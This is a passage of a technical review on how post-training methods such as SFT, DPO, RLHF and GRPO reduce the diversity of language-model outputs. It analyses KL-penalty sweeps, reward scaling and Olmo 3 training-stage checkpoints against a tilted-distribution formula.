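On this evidence, a set of answers with entirely different ideas would score only about 0.3 on the usual measure of semantic diversity, one minus mean cosine similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write metaphors on twelve topics and found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, or a diversity of 0.195. That is roughly two-thirds of the 0.3 baseline, a much milder loss than one would infer from the raw similarity. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different prompts. The baseline answers also came from models, so a shared writing style could inflate the similarity between them.

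Some excess similarity remains. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceed 0.8 similarity, compared with 61% in Jiang and colleagues' data under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often. This ratio is also approximate, because Jiang and colleagues' heat map appears to count requests by average similarity instead of counting individual pairs.

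The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the 43-model collection, 90.2% of answers mentioned a river, 3.3% mentioned weaving, and the rest were spread across many rare alternatives. The answers are concentrated, but the two-group description was wrong. Among the newer models' answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, whereas two equally common comparisons would give 2.

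Time was also among the least diverse of the twelve topics. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might be almost as repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without a human baseline, the study can show that models concentrate on the river, but not that they do so more than people.

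Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of six reward models. The correlation was weaker among answers that people rated about equally. If reward models give unequal scores to equally good answers, a small beta will magnify those errors. The weaker correlation is not strong evidence of such errors, however, because restricting a sample to a narrow range of quality lowers correlations even when the scorer is just as accurate.

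### Concepts and viewpoints

Researchers who want to replace survey respondents with language models need the models' answers to vary as people's do. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested five pairs of seven-billion-parameter models. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference training, with either human or AI feedback.

In the first task, 150 simulated people per model named the color they most associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. The score compares the distance between one person's two answers with the distance between different people's answers. Human participants in an earlier experiment scored 15.82, and every model scored well below that. Preference training lowered the score by a further 0.495 on average. When the prompt gave no persona, every simulated person was a draw from the same distribution, so the score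 reflects only how widely the answers spread.

The second task asked which of two animals, or two politicians, was more like a third. A statistical clustering model then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each item. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored far lower, and preference training reduced the probability by 0.079 on average. In some conditions, however, the preference-trained model built on Google's Gemma was at least as diverse as the other model in its pair.

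Both effects of preference training are statistically clear but modest, and models without it were also much less diverse than people. Some of that gap may come from the format, since people clicked on color chips while models had to write color codes. The model pairs also don't cleanly isolate preference training. Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, for example, share a base model but were fine-tuned on different data. The color comparison leaves out the pair that best isolates DPO, Tulu 2 before and after DPO, because the earlier model gave too many invalid answers.

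A narrow default is less of a problem if users can ask for another view and get it. Sorensen and colleagues observed that released instruction-tuned models follow such requests less well than their base models on a broad set of tasks. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, investigated why with a controlled experiment. They trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. Each training run always rewarded the same side of one of six value dimensions, so covering both sides of all six took twelve runs per model.

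After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on every unseen question. The share of questions it could answer from either side when instructed fell from 88% to 0.9%. Its ability to recognize which answer matched which value also fell, from 76% to 11%, so most of the failures look like confusion rather than refusal. A short round of training on recognition alone brought both abilities back above 90% while largely preserving the new default.

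The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested view, scores for the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. So the multiple-choice test, which showed a near-total loss, overstates the loss a user would notice in conversation.

RLHF produced the same pattern, and a weaker KL penalty made it stronger. Dierking and colleagues define beta as the inverse of the coefficient used here. After conversion to this report's definition, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on 52% of questions at a beta of 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. Lowering beta further made little consistent difference. The increase as beta falls agrees with the formula, but the percentages are less reliable than they seem because the trained models often put less than half of their probability on the two permitted answer letters.

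The formula explains the new default more easily than the lost flexibility. It applies to each prompt separately, and the training prompts did not include instructions to take a side. The model's responses to prompts with such instructions depended on how it generalized, which the formula does not cover.

### Variety among good answers

Two studies argue that most of the variety chat models lose was not worth having. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including the Tulu models that the Allen Institute for AI built on them. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, each describing an input but not what to do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input.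 Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched. For 100 story prompts, a language model judged the quality and similarity of the stories.

The table gives the change from SFT models to preference-trained models as an effect size, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 or below -0.8 is large.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
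|---|---|---|
| Quality (validity for programs) | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Diversity of content, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Diversity of content, counting quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Diversity of content, valid programs only | −1.31 | not tested |
| Distinct four-word sequences (EAD) | −0.83 | +1.48 |

Preference-trained models produced more distinct usable programs than the SFT models did because they produced more usable programs overall. Among the usable programs, they repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. If the reward depended only on whether a program was usable, the formula predicts that the relative proportions of usable programs would stay the same. Real preference rewards also distinguish between usable programs, so the extra repetition does not contradict the formula.

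The published scoring rule for programs counts a valid and an invalid program as different from each other. If half of a model's programs were invalid and the other half were identical, the model would score about 0.5, while a model whose programs were all valid and differed in 40% of pairs would score 0.4. Some of the measured gain over base models, which produced many invalid programs, may reflect this rule. The story score multiplies dissimilarity by the quality of both texts and does not have this problem, but it relies on a single model's judgments.

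Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They sampled five answers from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and five from its chat version for each of 434 controversial questions and 50 requests for advice or information. They measured similarity as the share of word stems that two answers had in common. On the controversial questions, it rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat version, and average answer length rose from 37 to 412 words. On the other requests, similarity rose from 0.11 to 0.34 and length from 149 to 552 words. Longer texts on one topic tend to share more words, so length probably accounts for part of the rise in similarity.

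Lake and colleagues then asked GPT-4 whether the chat model's answer to an advice or information request covered the content of each base-model answer. Most base-model answers with content the chat model left out were unhelpful, and the chat model covered most of the helpful ones. On the controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. The chat model also took the same stance more consistently from one sample to the next. The paper's title describes this change as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different answers, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer presents the range of reasonable views.

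Such merging is compatible with the tilted distribution, which can favor long, balanced answers if the reference model already gives them some probability. Lake and colleagues found that the base model could write answers very similar to the chat model's when given a few examples and hints about content. Their experiment does not show how likely the base model was to write such answers without the examples.

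The disagreement with the studies of names, ideas and concepts is mostly about what to count. Those studies measure how much answers differ, whatever their quality. Shypula and colleagues count variety only among successful answers, while Lake and colleagues include variety within a single answer. These measures suit someone who wants a working program or an overview of a debate. They are less relevant to fiction, where one story cannot contain the plots of ten others. They also don't help a researcher who wants simulated respondents to hold different opinions, because a thousand balanced answers do not reproduce a divided population. Judging quality can also hide a loss of diversity. If GPT-4 gives low ratings to the same unusual answers as the raters behind the chat model, those answers will disappear in training, and the evaluation will miss the loss because it counts them as unhelpful.

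### Why finished models cannot reveal the cause

Comparing a chat model's probabilities with those of its base model tests the formula only if the reward and beta are known independently. Otherwise, the formula can fit any result. Suppose that both models give some probability to every answer, and take DPO's log-ratio, β log(π(y) / π₀(y)), as the reward, where π is the chat model and π₀ is the base model. For any beta, the chat model is then exactly the tilted distribution for that reward, no matter how narrow it is or what made it narrow.

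Released chat models also don't show how much each stage of training contributed to the loss of diversity. The log-ratio between a finished model and its base model is the sum of the log-ratios from each stage, and an outsider sees only the total. A chat model that always writes about lighthouses could have learned to do so from SFT examples, from raters' preferences or from an optimizer that overshot its target. Llama 2 Chat differs from its base model in all of these respects, and companies that keep their training methods private don't disclose even the number of stages. Comparisons of released models can therefore show how much diversity fell and in what way, but identifying the cause requires checkpoints from between the stages or experiments that change one factor at a time.

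## Experiments that vary the KL penalty

Developers who control the training can test the formula most directly by training the same model several times, changing only beta, and measuring diversity after each run. According to the formula, as beta grows large, the trained model must return to the reference model and recover its diversity. As beta shrinks, the output should narrow toward the highest-reward answers, although diversity can rise along the way if the reward favors answers that the reference model rarely gives. A weaker penalty went with less diversity in three of the four sweeps below, and with more diversity in the oldest one.

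### From SFT to RLHF on Reddit summaries

The oldest sweep is part of a broader comparison by Kirk and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2024. They started PPO from the LLaMA model they had fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, froze the first 80% of its layers, tried five learning rates and kept the run with the highest reward. They measured diversity by scoring sixteen summaries per post.

At a beta of 0.05, the RLHF model's per-input diversity was much lower than the SFT model's on both EAD and SBERT. The across-input gap was far smaller, and NLI diversity barely differed. Kirk and colleagues give the LLaMA scores only in charts, but they tabulate the same comparison for OPT, an older family of models. These are the scores for the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

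| Measure | Per input, SFT | Per input, RLHF | Across inputs, SFT | Across inputs, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SBERT diversity | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI diversity | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen copies of one summary would have an EAD of about 0.06, so this model wrote nearly the same summary every time for a given post. Its summaries of different posts were still as varied as the SFT model's. The four smaller OPT models collapsed somewhat less, with per-input EAD between 0.13 and 0.16. NLI diversity fell sharply at every OPT size, so LLaMA's flat NLI score does not generalize even within the same paper.

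A collapse this severe is compatible with the formula at a beta of 0.05, because the penalty for it is small. Suppose the SFT model writes a particular summary once in a million samples. A policy that always writes that summary has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the SFT model, so the penalty is 0.69 reward units. In the main LLaMA run, the mean reward moved between roughly −1 and 1, so a gain large enough to offset this penalty is plausible. A comparison at a single beta can't show whether the loss of diversity has the predicted size.

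Kirk and colleagues also tested instruction-following models and found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that this was because their measures suit short texts. Later results suggest that the finding was specific to their setup. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four models of one to seven billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with rated answers. SBERT diversity fell in all four, from between 0.31 and 0.36 after SFT to between 0.22 and 0.27 after RLHF. Distinct-n, which measures variety in wording, changed less consistently and rose slightly in one model, from 0.215 to 0.235.

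### A stronger penalty that reduced diversity

Kirk and colleagues next trained the LLaMA summarizer with KL penalty coefficients (beta) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 to test whether a stronger penalty would increase diversity at some loss of quality. Higher penalties instead made the summaries less diverse, and GPT-4 generally chose them over the reference summaries less often.

Part of this pattern fits the theory. A weaker penalty could make the summaries more varied if, for example, raters liked unusual details, so more diversity at 0.01 than at 0.05 would not contradict it.

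The results at large betas are harder to explain. The formula predicts the SFT model at an infinite beta, and that model was much more diverse than the RLHF model at 0.05. Yet the models with betas above 0.05 were even less diverse than the one at 0.05. For the formula to hold, diversity would have to drop steeply between an infinite beta and 1.0, then partly recover as beta fell to 0.05.

The KL bound could rule this out if the range of the rewards, R, were known. At a beta of 1.0, the divergence cannot exceed R²/8, which is 0.5 nats for a range of 2 and 12.5 nats for a range of 10. Kirk and colleagues do not report the range for these runs. The range covers every summary the SFT model could write, including nonsense, so it may be much wider than the change in average reward.

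Another limit needs only the average reward. The SFT model pays no penalty, so a trained policy does at least as well on the objective only if its gain in reward covers its own penalty. This means that

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ (E[r] under π − E[r] under π₀) / β

In the main run, mean reward rose by at most about 2. The optimal average reward falls as beta rises, so if that run came near its optimum, the optimal gain at a beta of 1.0 is no larger. The optimal policy's divergence from the SFT model is then at most about 2 nats. At that divergence, one summary can make up half of the policy's output only if the SFT model already wrote it at least about once in 200 samples. A severe loss of diversity at a beta of 1.0 would therefore suggest that the trained policy scored worse on the training objective than the SFT model did.

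This points to a failure of training rather than of the formula, but the cause is unknown. Several explanations are possible, all untested:

- **Too few runs.** The error bars show how much scores vary between posts, not between training runs. A single bad run at a high beta could have reversed the trend, though Kirk and colleagues saw little variation between random seeds when they trained the OPT models with RLHF.
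- **Runs that had not converged.** Kirk and colleagues published training curves only for the main run, which leveled off after about 250 steps. Slow training alone would not explain the result, however. A run with a large beta starts close to its optimum, so if it had barely moved, it would have kept the SFT model's diversity.
- **Noisy penalties.** PPO estimates the KL divergence from sampled summaries. Each summary's log-ratio can be far from the average, and a beta of 1.0 multiplies that noise by twenty compared with a beta of 0.05. Noise could push the policy away from the SFT model, although it's not obvious why this would narrow the output instead of scattering it.
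- **Interference from the value function.** PPO also trains a predictor of future reward. Here the predictor shared most of its network with the policy and began with a random output layer. Its errors could have altered the policy in ways that the objective does not reward.

The frozen layers are an unlikely cause. They limit which distributions the policy can reach, but it can always reach the SFT model's distribution, which is close to the target when beta is large.

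### Sweeps in which a weaker penalty reduced diversity

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on human preferences between chatbot replies. They used DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), with several betas for each. IPO replaces the reward with the probability that one answer beats another. KTO draws on the finding from psychology that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Lowering beta raised self-BLEU with all three methods, which means the replies shared more phrases.

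IPO's loss function shows why beta should have this effect. For each pair of answers, training pushes the difference between the two log-ratios, log(π(y) / π₀(y)), toward 1/(2β). The target is 10 at a beta of 0.05 and 50 at a beta of 0.01. A given beta has a different effect in DPO, where the size of the difference depends on how consistently raters prefer one answer. Gorbatovski and colleagues accordingly settled on a beta of 0.01 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO and KTO. KTO's loss does not have the same derivation from the KL-penalized objective, so its result is better evidence for the general direction of the effect than for the formula.

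Gorbatovski and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but kept only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and applied a top-p of 0.7, so the samples don't come from the models' full distributions. When a model gives one token a probability above 70%, top-p makes that token certain. This can turn mild concentration into exact repetition, so the direction of the trend is more informative than its size.

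The paper's main purpose was to test versions of these methods that update the reference model during training. If training reaches the optimum π₀ exp(r/β), up to normalization, and this policy becomes the new reference, then a further round with the same reward has the optimum π₀ exp(2r/β). A single round with half the beta has the same optimum. The formula therefore predicts that updating the reference has the same effect as lowering beta, and gives the same quality at any given level of diversity.

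The updated versions did move further from the SFT model, as this argument predicts, but they also received better ratings from GPT-4 at the same self-BLEU. This advantage would not exist if both versions had learned the same reward and reached their optima. So even a sweep in the expected direction does not establish that the trained models match the formula.

Sun and colleagues ran a smaller test with PPO, training Google's open model Gemma-2B at betas of 0.05 and 0.075. They drew ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. The higher beta gave more diverse answers and a lower reward. They measured diversity with distinct-n, EAD, self-BLEU and SBERT, so the result does not depend on a single measure.

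The direction of the change agrees with the formula, and an effect from such a small change in beta is plausible. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and differ by 0.1 in reward, the better one becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other at a beta of 0.05 and 3.8 times as likely at 0.075. But two betas on one model are weak evidence. They cannot show whether diversity keeps rising toward the SFT model's level as beta increases, which is the prediction that Kirk and colleagues' result conflicts with.

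### Verifiable rewards

The formula makes a much more precise prediction when a program marks answers as right or wrong. Correct answers all get the same reward, so under the formula they keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the reference model. Changing beta should therefore affect how often the model is right but not how varied its correct answers are.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a set of tasks that can test this. Each problem has several solutions, and a program identifies both whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses. One task asks for an expression that equals 18 and uses the numbers 3, 6 and 9 once each. Both 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 / 3 are correct, and they count as different solutions. Other tasks involve coloring a graph, writing a short Python function, choosing steps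 that solve an equation, and selecting ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits.

Their diversity score is pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of the model's correct answers that use solution c. This is one minus the collision probability among correct answers, so wrong answers cannot inflate it. A model that always uses the same solution scores 0, and one that divides its correct answers evenly among m solutions scores 1 − 1/m.

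d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B at betas of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with the original model as the reference. On average across the three tasks where the original model gave enough correct answers to score, a higher beta preserved more diversity but reduced pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

The results varied by task. On the snack problems, the untrained model had a PCMD of 0.91, about what eleven equally common solutions would give. With a beta of 0.3, the trained model had a PCMD of 0.931 and a pass@8 of 0.825. Without the penalty, PCMD fell to 0.000, which means the correct answers to each problem nearly always used the same solution. On the equation problems, a beta of 0.3 gave a PCMD of only 0.099 and a pass@8 of 0.207. A different method, which trains the model on stored solutions, reached a pass@8 of 0.816 on those problems,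 so the penalty seems to have limited learning.

The formula can explain why a strong penalty reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. At a beta of 0.3, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/0.3), or 28. A model that starts out right 10% of the time would reach 76%, but one that starts at 0.1% would reach only 2.7%, for a pass@8 of about 0.2. A fixed beta therefore helps most on tasks where the model already has some success. The penalty also has more diversity to preserve where the model's answers are already varied.

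The link between beta and PCMD is a different matter. It matches the intuition that a weaker penalty means less diversity, but it conflicts with the formula, which predicts the same PCMD at every positive beta. The snack result at 0.3 fits this prediction, since 0.931 is close to the untrained model's 0.91. The decline at lower betas does not. (The collapse with no penalty at all is no contradiction, because any distribution over correct answers is then optimal.)

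Some of the decline could come from how the score is computed. PCMD requires at least two correct answers to a problem, so training changes which problems are included in the average. If a model learns to solve new problems in only one way each, the average falls even if its answers to problems it could already solve stay as varied. This seems unlikely to account for the whole trend, but a comparison on a fixed set of problems would show whether it does.

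A more likely explanation is that when beta is small, the objective hardly penalizes a policy for missing the optimum. Suppose a model starts with eleven equally common solutions and ends up using only one. If it is as accurate as the tilted distribution, its KL divergence from that distribution is log 11, or 2.4 nats. This lowers the objective by 0.72 at a beta of 0.3, nearly as much as the reward for a correct answer. At a beta of 0.001, it lowers the objective by only 0.0024, which a rise in accuracy of a quarter of a percentage point would offset. The formula's optimum keeps all eleven solutions at both values of beta, but the penalty for dropping ten of them is substantial only at the larger value.

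In sweeps with preference rewards, lowering beta narrows the target and also weakens the force that holds the policy near it. Both effects reduce diversity, so a falling diversity score cannot show how much each one contributed. Binary rewards separate the two effects because the target's mix of correct answers stays the same as beta changes.

### Changing the reward instead of beta

In the formula, reward and beta matter only through their ratio, so doubling the reward should have the same effect on diversity as halving beta. A developer could also test the formula by rescaling the reward, but all four sweeps vary beta and leave the reward's scale unchanged.

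Sun and colleagues report the average reward and SBERT diversity before and after RLHF for four models on two datasets. The three cases with the largest gains in reward (1.40 to 1.45) also had the largest losses of diversity (0.15 to 0.22), and all three were on Reddit summaries. This pattern is consistent with larger reward differences causing more narrowing, but it is only rough evidence because the gain in reward is an outcome of training, not a setting that the researchers controlled. Each base model also had its own reward model, so rewards may not be comparable across models.

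Reward scale matters in practice because many training programs adjust it automatically. One common adjustment, called whitening, subtracts the mean reward μ and divides by the standard deviation σ. The mean has no effect on the optimum. The division changes the objective to

E[r] / σ − β · KL = (1/σ) · (E[r] − σβ · KL)

The factor in front does not affect which policy is best, so the optimum is the same as for the original reward with a beta of σβ. A stated beta of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.1 on the original scale if the rewards have a standard deviation of 2, and to 0.025 if their standard deviation is 0.5.

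The effective beta also depends on where the penalty enters the calculation. Kirk and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward before they compute and normalize the advantages (how much better an answer did than expected). Normalizing therefore scales the reward and penalty together, which changes the size of the updates but not the effective beta. The "reward whitening" in Sun and colleagues' paper applies only to a novelty bonus that their method adds, so it does not rescale the preference reward.

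Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for verifiable rewards, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ. If the KL penalty is a separate term, as it usually is in GRPO, the effective beta is σβ, which varies between prompts and changes during training as the model's answers change.

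If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. It is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.1 when 99% are, so in a large group the penalty is five times weaker, relative to the reward, on a nearly solved problem than on one the model solves half the time. Small groups limit this effect. With sixteen answers, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.24, when exactly one answer's reward differs from the rest. A group with identical rewards gives no reward signal.

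Applied to preference rewards, the same division could reduce diversity most where variety does the least harm. For example, the poems sampled for one request might all be about equally good, with rewards that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 turns a reward gap of 0.1 into a gap of 1. At a beta of 0.05, the better of two poems that were equally likely under the reference model would then become 485 million times as likely as the other, instead of 7.4 times. If the rewards had a standard deviation of 2, the division would shrink the gaps and preserve more of the reference model's variety. This follows from the algebra, but confirming it in trained models would require an experiment.

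d'Aliberti and colleagues do compare GRPO with Dr.GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Both lost diversity in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They measured the average number of different correct solutions beyond the first among eight answers, which fell by 98–99% in the smallest model and by 42–72% in the larger ones. Because these runs had no KL penalty, they cannot test the effective beta: without a penalty, rescaling the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The comparison does show that dividing by the standard deviation is not necessary for collapse.

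Developers who tune beta may compensate for reward scale without measuring it. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that tuning beta is important for PPO's performance. Picking the beta with the best benchmark scores sets the ratio of reward to penalty, but that ratio can't be determined from beta alone. Reporting the spread of rewards among the reference model's answers to each prompt would make betas from different papers easier to compare.

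### The sweeps compared

The table's last column compares each result with the formula, which is a stricter test than checking whether diversity is lower when the penalty is weaker.

| Study | Method and model | Betas | Diversity measure | Effect of a higher beta | Agreement with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | PPO, LLaMA 7B | 0.01 to 1.0 | EAD, SBERT, NLI | Less diversity | Probably not: large betas should restore the SFT model's diversity, but the reward range is unknown |
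| Gorbatovski and colleagues | DPO, IPO and KTO, Pythia 2.8B | Several, including 0.01 and 0.05 for DPO | Self-BLEU | More diversity | Yes in direction; size untested |
| Sun and colleagues | PPO, Gemma-2B | 0.05 and 0.075 | Distinct-n, EAD, self-BLEU, SBERT | More diversity | Yes in direction; only two betas |
| d'Aliberti and colleagues | Dr.GRPO with a KL penalty, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.001 to 0.3 | PCMD | More diversity on average, depending on the task | Only in part: PCMD should be the same at every positive beta |

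## How much diversity is lost at supervised fine-tuning

The tilted distribution starts from the reference model, which is usually the SFT model, so no value of beta can account for diversity lost during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of Olmo 3 checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI saved between training stages and released. Their results limit how much of the difference in diversity between base models and chat models the formula could explain.

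### Three lineages of Olmo 3

The comparison covers thirteen models, each with seven billion parameters, in three lineages derived from one base model. The fifteen tasks include summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and conversations about contested values. Each model answered every prompt sixteen times.

The Think models reason at length before they answer. They go through SFT on about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct models answer directly. They start from the Think SFT checkpoint and go through another round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples. These examples have no reasoning traces, and their answers come from a wider range of models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The Instruct models then go through DPO,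 with somewhat different preference pairs, and the same kind of reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

The table gives the change in semantic diversity (one minus mean cosine similarity) at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
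|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's diversity loss came at supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The KL-penalized objective describes only the DPO stage, so the tilted-distribution formula applies only to the diversity lost there, which was 4 points for Think and 23 of the 66 points that Instruct lost.

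The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety, but they improved much less than the finished Think and Instruct models. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for Think and Instruct. The RL-Zero models were trained without a KL penalty, so the tilted-distribution formula can't be used to predict their diversity.

The −38 for Instruct combines two rounds of SFT. The first, on reasoning data and shared with Think, removed 62 points, and the second, on broader data, restored 24. On the median task, the second round restored 40% of the loss from the first. SFT can therefore widen a model's output as well as narrow it, although the second round narrowed it further on two tasks.

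Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader SFT data shift the sharpest drop to DPO. That is true of some tasks but not of the average, where SFT still removed more. In the Instruct lineage, DPO took more than SFT on six of the fifteen tasks. A few examples show how much the tasks differ:

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
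| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |
| Algebra problems (MATH) | −63 | +5 | −10 | −42 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Real user requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |

On stories and contested values, where people are most likely to miss the variety, SFT did most of the damage in both lineages.

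DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little left to lose. This is probably part of the reason, but DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's remaining diversity, 37% compared with only about a tenth of Think's. At Instruct's rate, Think would have lost 14 points instead of 4. The preference data may explain some of the difference. Instruct's pairs came from answers without reasoning, and they included multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

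The reinforcement learning stage changed diversity only slightly on average. More than half of Instruct's total loss at this stage came from one task, the GSM8K school math problems, where diversity fell by 37 points after rising by 21 during DPO.

### Varied wording, similar meaning

Lexical diversity, measured by EAD, was however higher in the finished Think model than in the base model on ten of the fifteen tasks. It was lower on two sets of math problems, two of programming problems and one of news summaries. Lexical and semantic diversity diverged most on stories, where EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that post-trained models express the same content in varied words.

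The rise in EAD after SFT probably overstates how much more the wording varies between stories. EAD pools the n-grams of all sixteen answers, so it also falls when a single answer repeats itself. Base models often repeat themselves when they have to write a story from a plain prompt, as Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues noted in *Mind the Gap* (2025). A base model stuck in a loop can have a low EAD even if its sixteen stories have nothing in common. Some of the increase after SFT may come from less repetition within stories. The fall in semantic diversity does not have this problem, because that metric compares whole answers with one another.

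Logical diversity fell least on open-ended tasks. On the prompts about contested values, the NLI score fell from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. A score of 1 means neutrality, and anything above it means net contradiction. Think's answers to the same question therefore still contradict each other more than they agree, even though their embeddings are similar. The score can't distinguish a range of considered positions from inconsistency.

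### Removed errors and lost alternatives

A drop in diversity is welcome if the missing answers were wrong. For tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, Karouzos and colleagues computed semantic diversity over all answers and over only the correct ones. If diversity also drops among the correct answers, training removed good alternatives as well as errors.

The last column below shows the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers, calculated from the published scores of the base model and the finished Instruct model.

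| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
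| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all the lost variety came from failed programs. On the other five tasks, most of the drop remains when only correct answers count. Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat different shares. They attribute 38% of the drop on MBPP to genuine narrowing, but their scores imply about 62%, so the 38% appears to be the share that came from removed errors.

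These shares are approximate because the scores for correct answers cover only the problems each model solved, and the base model tended to solve the easier ones. Measures designed for code give similar results on MBPP. One compares the syntax trees of correct programs and scores identical trees as 0. This score fell from 0.93 to 0.69 in Instruct on MBPP but stayed at 0.59 on HumanEval.

Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and keeping the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting among sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had less room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. An RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% of the algebra problems on a single attempt. Voting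 added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 for Think.

Summaries have no automatic check, but the judge's ratings suggest that poor quality inflated some of the diversity scores. After SFT, Instruct's news summaries beat the reference summaries only 20% of the time, compared with 48% for the base model. After DPO, they won 95% of the time. As quality improved during DPO, diversity fell by 53 points, the second-largest loss that DPO caused on any task.

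### What the lineages leave open

The Olmo 3 comparison is unusually detailed, but nobody assigned the SFT data at random or changed one property at a time. The data for Think and Instruct differ in the number and choice of teachers, the mix of tasks, and whether the examples contain reasoning. Any of these could explain why Think-SFT is narrower. Karouzos and colleagues therefore write that where diversity is lost "co-varies" with the data, though elsewhere they advise developers to avoid learning from only one or two teachers.

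The shared checkpoint also means that Instruct was trained on the narrow reasoning data first, so its score after SFT reflects both datasets and their order. Nobody knows how diverse a model would be after training on the Instruct data alone.

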